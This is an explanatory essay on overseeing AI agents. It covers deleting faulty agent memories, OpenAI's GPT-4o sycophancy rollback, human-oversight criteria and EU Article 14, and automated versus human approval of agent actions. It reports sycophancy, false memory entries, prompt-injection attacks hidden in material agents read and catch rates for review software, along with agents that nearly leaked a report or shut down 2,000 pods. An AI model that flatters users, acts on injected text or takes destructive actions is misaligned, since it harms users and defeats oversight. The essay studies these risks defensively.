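An agent can store records of far more past tasks than a person could review. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic deletion on three agents: one that answers questions about medical records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on a network. Each agent retrieved records of similar past tasks as examples and tended to copy them, including their mistakes.

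One rule deleted records that the agent seldom retrieved. A second rule deleted a record if, after a minimum number of uses, the agent's average score when using it was too low. A judge scored the agent on each use and also decided which new records to store. The table shows how often the agents succeeded with and without the second rule.

| Judge and rule | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
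|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable judge, no deletion | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Reliable judge, deleting unhelpful records | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Unreliable judge, no deletion | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Unreliable judge, deleting unhelpful records | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

Deletion helped all three agents when the judge was reliable, but made two of them worse when the judge was an unreliable language model. Xiong and colleagues call the reliable judge "human", but they simulated it by comparing the agent's output with the correct answer. A real person would make mistakes, so the results don't show that human deletion beats automatic deletion.

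Keeping bad records out made a bigger difference than deleting them later. The medical agent succeeded on 13.0% of tasks when it stored everything and 38.9% when it stored only what the reliable judge accepted. Deletion then added less than four percentage points. The rule for seldom-used records mainly saved space, shrinking this agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing accuracy.

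Both rules would probably keep the false supplier note, because the agent uses it every month and each payment looks successful once the bank accepts it. If the second rule required five uses before deleting anything, the agent would make at least five payments to the stranger first. The rule for seldom-used records might also remove an instruction the office needs once a year for its tax return.

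Automatic rules can also delete too much. In *FSFM*, a paper from the telecommunications company China Mobile, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report that in the company's own test, their system removed all hazardous content and kept more than 70% of high-value content. Suppose a system removed all ten false account numbers from 1,000 but also 30% of the genuine ones. At the costs used earlier, it would save $50,000 but waste $59,400 on 297 wrong deletions, so the office would do better to keep everything.

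### Removing search results about people

Search engines have more experience of such decisions. In 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, for example because the information is no longer relevant. The company has to weigh the request against the public's interest in finding the page. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) examined requests to Google covering 3.2 million web addresses. Google removed fewer than half of the addresses.

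That share is a poor measure of accuracy, since reasonable people can disagree about whether an old conviction still matters to the public. A regulator or court can overrule Google, but disputed cases are not a random sample of its decisions. Google's removals are also narrow in scope, because the page stays online and other searches can still find it. An office could set a similar limit by stopping an agent from using a customer's complaint in sales emails while keeping the complaint available to the complaints team.

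The comparison with requests to remove links from Google is limited, because somebody who makes such a request has already found the page and objected to it. Usually nobody has noticed the entry that an agent should forget, and finding it may be the hardest part.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

The decision to roll back a whole model affects far more people. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

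Before the release, the update did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because of the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

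The favourable results were weak evidence on this question, because people may like a flattering model as much as a good one. In an invented example, 5% of updates have a serious fault, and testers express doubts about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones. Their doubts raise the probability of a fault from 5% to 17%. If user trials go well for 80% of faulty updates and 90% of sound ones, a good trial lowers that probability only to 16%. If releasing a faulty update does ten times as much harm as delaying a sound one, the company should delay any update with more than a 9% probability of a fault, including this one.

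OpenAI's account doesn't show how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they doubted nearly every update, their doubts were weak evidence too. The company said it would be willing in future to block a release because of such doubts, even when the measurements looked good. Whether this policy improves its decisions depends on how many sound updates it also delays.

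The rollback removed the update's intended improvements along with the flattery, but OpenAI could carry it out within a day because it still had the old version. The change to the instructions took less time and was easier to reverse, and it limited the harm while the company prepared the rollback.

### Four ways to divide the decision

An office could let users search for and delete entries, have the agent propose deletions for a person to confirm, let entries expire unless somebody keeps them, or quarantine doubtful entries until a person reviews them. The studies described here did not measure how accurately people decide under any of these arrangements, so the predictions in the table are untested.

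| Arrangement | Predicted mistakes (untested) | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user searches and deletes | Most harmful entries stay because nobody looks; some users delete everything | Few people in *Ghost of the past* and Xu and colleagues' study found or used the controls |
| The agent proposes, a person confirms | People accept wrong proposals and overlook what the agent didn't propose | Users of the highlighting tool mostly changed highlighted text |
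| Entries expire, with human exceptions | Useful but seldom-used entries disappear; harmful ones survive until their date | Xiong and colleagues tested automatic deletion without people |
| Quarantine until review | Reviewers restore harmful entries out of habit, or never get to them | Prototypes and users' wishes only |

Searching works best when a person already knows that something is wrong. Amira can search for the account number after the supplier complains, but she has no reason to search before then. She may also choose too narrow a scope, because a search can miss messages that refer to a fact indirectly, as Ohrimenko notes.

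If the agent proposes deletions, automation bias could lead people to approve too many of them and to miss memories that the agent should have proposed deleting but didn't. The invoice agent, for example, has no reason to propose deleting a note that it treats as true. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) recommends that users be able to delete an agent's memories but that agents be unable to edit them. Asking users to confirm each deletion is consistent with this only if they really check the proposals. If they approve every one, the agent could in effect erase the record of its own mistakes.

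The main advantage of expiry over a person watching for rare errors is that it doesn't require anyone to stay alert. It suits information that loses its value predictably, such as a temporary payment procedure, and the expiry date could come from the document itself. Its weakness is entries that people need past their expiry date. If the software prompts people about every expiring entry, they may learn to click "keep" without reading, much as they click "Always Allow" on approval prompts. Without a prompt, they may discover too late that an entry has gone. Expiry would do little for Amira's problem, because a false account number doesn't become less harmful with age.

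Whether quarantine saves more than deletion depends on how the reviewer checks the flagged records. Suppose the detector from the section on alerts screens 1,000 account numbers, ten of them false, and flags about 58, including nine of the false ones. At the costs used earlier, deleting all the flagged numbers would save the office about $35,000 compared with keeping everything. Quarantining them and telephoning every supplier would save about $41,000. But a reviewer who skips the calls and, like Ben, recognizes only 60% of the false numbers would save about $27,000, even if his time cost nothing. In that case, the office would do better to delete the flagged numbers and ask the suppliers for them again.

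Ben would be well worth having as a reviewer if each instruction were to withhold $20,000. Deleting all 58 flagged instructions would save the office $45,000 but cost it nearly $1 million through wrong deletions. Ben would still miss 40% of the false instructions, but he would wrongly delete few enough genuine ones to leave the office about $17,000 ahead, provided it held the payments while he decided.

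## When a human approval counts as oversight

If Ben approves a payment he has no way to judge, the office's records look the same as if he had checked it. Whether his approval counts as oversight matters to regulators, who require human oversight of some AI systems, and to Ben, who may be blamed if the money goes to a stranger.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively only with four things:

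- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognize a risk and know what would reduce it
- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests

On this account, someone who meets the first three of these conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. Effective oversight therefore requires a morally responsible person who also wants to do the job properly. The table applies the conditions to four operators.

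| Operator | Power | Information | Self-control | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | Yes | Possibly | Doubtful if the work is very dull | Doubtful if they only want to finish |
| Is attentive but sees only a command | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is an expert, but the stop button works too late | Not over harm already done | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sets rules but sees no individual action | Over kinds of action | About kinds of action | Yes | Yes |

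Suppose Ben approves all 200 payments in a day. If he could recognize the false ones but approves them because he wants to go home, his intentions are at fault and he is to blame for what he lets through. If the work is so dull that no normal person could concentrate on it, he lacks self-control and, on Sterz and colleagues' account, is not responsible, even though the log is the same as in the first case.

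Amira is attentive, but a prompt that reads "pay the March invoice" doesn't tell her the account number. If she notices that the number is missing and the office lets her hold the payment until she has seen it, she can still oversee the payment. But she has little real choice if her manager reprimands her for every delay.

How much harm the expert can prevent depends on the kind of harm. In the mailbox example, the user could not save the emails the agent had deleted before she reacted, but she saved the rest by pressing the stop button. If the agent makes a single irreversible payment, stopping it afterwards saves nothing. The stop button is then what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, because it only seems to give the expert influence.

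A manager who writes the rule "never pay an account that isn't in the supplier register" may prevent more harm than any reviewer, provided software enforces it. But she hasn't approved any particular payment. To oversee the agent, she also needs to see some of what it does, such as a weekly sample of its payments, and be able to change the rule.

The conditions help explain why oversight failed, but they don't measure how well it works. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the setting. An office could decide that Amira has enough information and still not know whether she catches 20% or 80% of false payments. To find out, it would need to plant test cases.

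### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design the systems it classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Where appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

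- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state

Two competent people must separately confirm an identification made by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it. Exceptions may apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

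Sterz and colleagues find that most of this list matches their conditions, although little in it corresponds to the condition of fitting intentions. They also point out that the list mentions the system's output but not its input. Amira's problem is in the input, because the agent took the false account number from its own notes.

Article 14's requirement on automation bias may achieve little if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training and instructions don't reliably prevent it. The article also sets no minimum catch rate or maximum response time. A provider could supply a clear warning and a working stop button, and the overseer might still miss most errors. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight.

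These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

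The same regulation relaxed a separate duty on staff knowledge of AI, so that companies must support their employees' learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk, so Amira's office may have no duties under Article 14.

### Oversight as cover for a flawed system

A legal requirement for oversight could do harm. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people can't reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors, so requiring a reviewer mainly creates a false sense of security. Officials feel able to adopt a flawed system because somebody will check its output, and the agency can avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. According to Sterz and colleagues, critics such as Green want evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone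 relies on their oversight.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since people have caught automated errors in some settings, and that nobody should dismiss oversight before defining what makes it effective. This is a fair answer to the claim that oversight never works, but it doesn't address Green's concern about legitimacy. An agency can adopt a good definition and still appoint a reviewer who catches almost nothing, which would be harder to do if it first had to show evidence that the oversight works.

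The harm from an oversight rule also depends on what the agency would have done without it. The false reassurance is harmful if officials would otherwise have rejected or repaired the system, but even a weak reviewer may prevent a few errors if they would have used it with no reviewer. Automated reviewers can also give false reassurance. For example, an office might let an agent make risky payments because software with a high published catch rate is checking them.

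### Operators who take the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident even if they had little control over the system. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who are legally responsible for the aircraft even while software is flying it.

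Amira would fit this description if she approved the request "pay the March invoice". Her approval would be the last human action before the money leaves, so the log would show her name and not the name of the designer who left the account number off the screen.

Elish drew the idea from several high-profile accidents and their media coverage, and these cases can't show how often operators take unfair blame. Some operators have more control than her idea suggests. In the Tempe crash, for example, the operator would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road, though the NTSB also criticized the company. Sterz and colleagues' account allows for such cases because it holds that several people can be responsible for the same harm if each had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent it.

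Restricting operators' choices can also change how responsible they feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people watch a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Depending on the group, an AI system let them choose from all six possible actions or from four, two or one, always including the correct one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. People with one available action had made better decisions until then, but they felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups. People with two available actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

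Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting couldn't save the drone. An approval prompt also offers one action and a way to refuse it. But refusing a false payment prevents the harm, so people who answer approval prompts may feel more responsible than the drone operators with one option did. The AI's restrictions were always correct, so the experiment doesn't show how well people with only one option would notice if that option were bad.

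### The argument for automated review

People catch few dangerous actions and an automated reviewer catches more, so the reviewer should handle routine approvals. Anthropic has acted on this argument. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps. The test results it published in August covered only Claude Code.

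The first premise is true of Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Better screens might raise that figure, but by the earlier estimate, people would deny only about 14% of harmful actions when harm is rare, even with Hossain and colleagues' best display. Better screens would therefore probably help most if software first removed the harmless requests, so that a larger share of the requests people saw were harmful.

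The software blocked 89% of the commands in Anthropic's test, which is good support for the second premise as far as those commands go. New kinds of harm are a harder test. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. Anthropic strengthened the software using some of these attacks, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The software caught about half of the unseen attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Overall, its miss rate on the unseen attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

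This suggests that the improvements extend to new attacks of similar kinds, but it is weak evidence about harms that neither company thought of. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list everything an agent might do, so testing before release can't replace human supervision during use. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on the software's catch rate alone, but it doesn't show that people do better with unfamiliar harms, since people who approve an obviously dangerous command may approve a strange one too.

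Results for one automated reviewer may not hold for another. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs hid attacks in material that agents read. The attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model 19.03% of the time without automated review and 5.83% of the time with it. They succeeded against Claude models only 0.09% of the time without a reviewer and never in auto mode, so these tests show little about what auto mode adds. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

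### Do people and software miss the same actions?

A person could still be useful by catching what the software misses. Anthropic's test counted how often this happened.

| | Software blocked the command | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the software blocked, but only 5.2% (six of 116) of those it allowed. If the testers' misses were unrelated to the software's, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. People and software therefore tended to miss the same commands. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few obscure ones might account for the pattern.

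The case for adding human review depends on this second rate, not on how many dangerous commands people catch overall. If a better screen raised it from 5% to 50%, the share of dangerous commands getting past both checks would fall from 10.4% to 5.5%. Showing people facts that the software doesn't have might do this. Making the same command easier to read probably wouldn't help as much, because the software has already read it.

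If Ben misunderstands an invoice, one office loses money, but an attacker who finds a flaw in widely used review software can exploit it in thousands of offices. The developer can, however, fix the flaw for everybody at once.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion depends on what counts as routine. The false payment looks exactly like a routine one, so an office would do better to define a routine action by how much harm it could do and whether anyone can undo it than by how ordinary it looks.

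### Replacing human review or redesigning it

Defenders of automated review can argue that many users already switch approval prompts off or click through them, so automated review gives these users a check they would otherwise lack. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped one of the company's own agents from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload failed, and another from shutting down processes across about 2,000 pods (units that run software). The reviewing software's catch rate also stayed the same however long a session lasted. And if people can't judge what they are approving, removing the prompt also removes the false reassurance that worries Green and the unfair blame that worries Elish.

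People who want to redesign human review can answer that the low catch rate may be due as much to the present prompts as to the reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost none of the tools they need to do so. Software will still send people some decisions, which are likely to be difficult. If people no longer review anything else, they may lose the skills those decisions require. Some decisions also depend on facts that only a person can get, such as what the supplier says when Amira calls.

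The defenders have the better case for frequent, minor actions that are easy to reverse, because human review adds little and each extra prompt takes up reviewers' attention. The case for redesign is stronger for a first payment to a new account, where a mistake is expensive and a phone call can confirm whether the payment is correct.

### Who answers for the software's mistakes

Handing approval to software doesn't make the software responsible for its mistakes. As Faas and colleagues note, most philosophical accounts hold that only people can be moral agents. If auto mode allows the false payment, it would be unfair to blame Amira for an approval she never gave. But the office chose to let the agent pay without her, and could have required a check against the supplier register. The provider built the reviewer, probably knows its weaknesses better than any customer, and may have made it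 the default. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, people at both companies can be responsible for what they knew and could have changed.

The office should decide in advance who checks a sample of the payments the software allowed, who can tighten the rules, and who repays a supplier after a mistake. Otherwise, the office may blame the provider, the provider may point to its warning that automated review doesn't eliminate risk, and the supplier may go unpaid.
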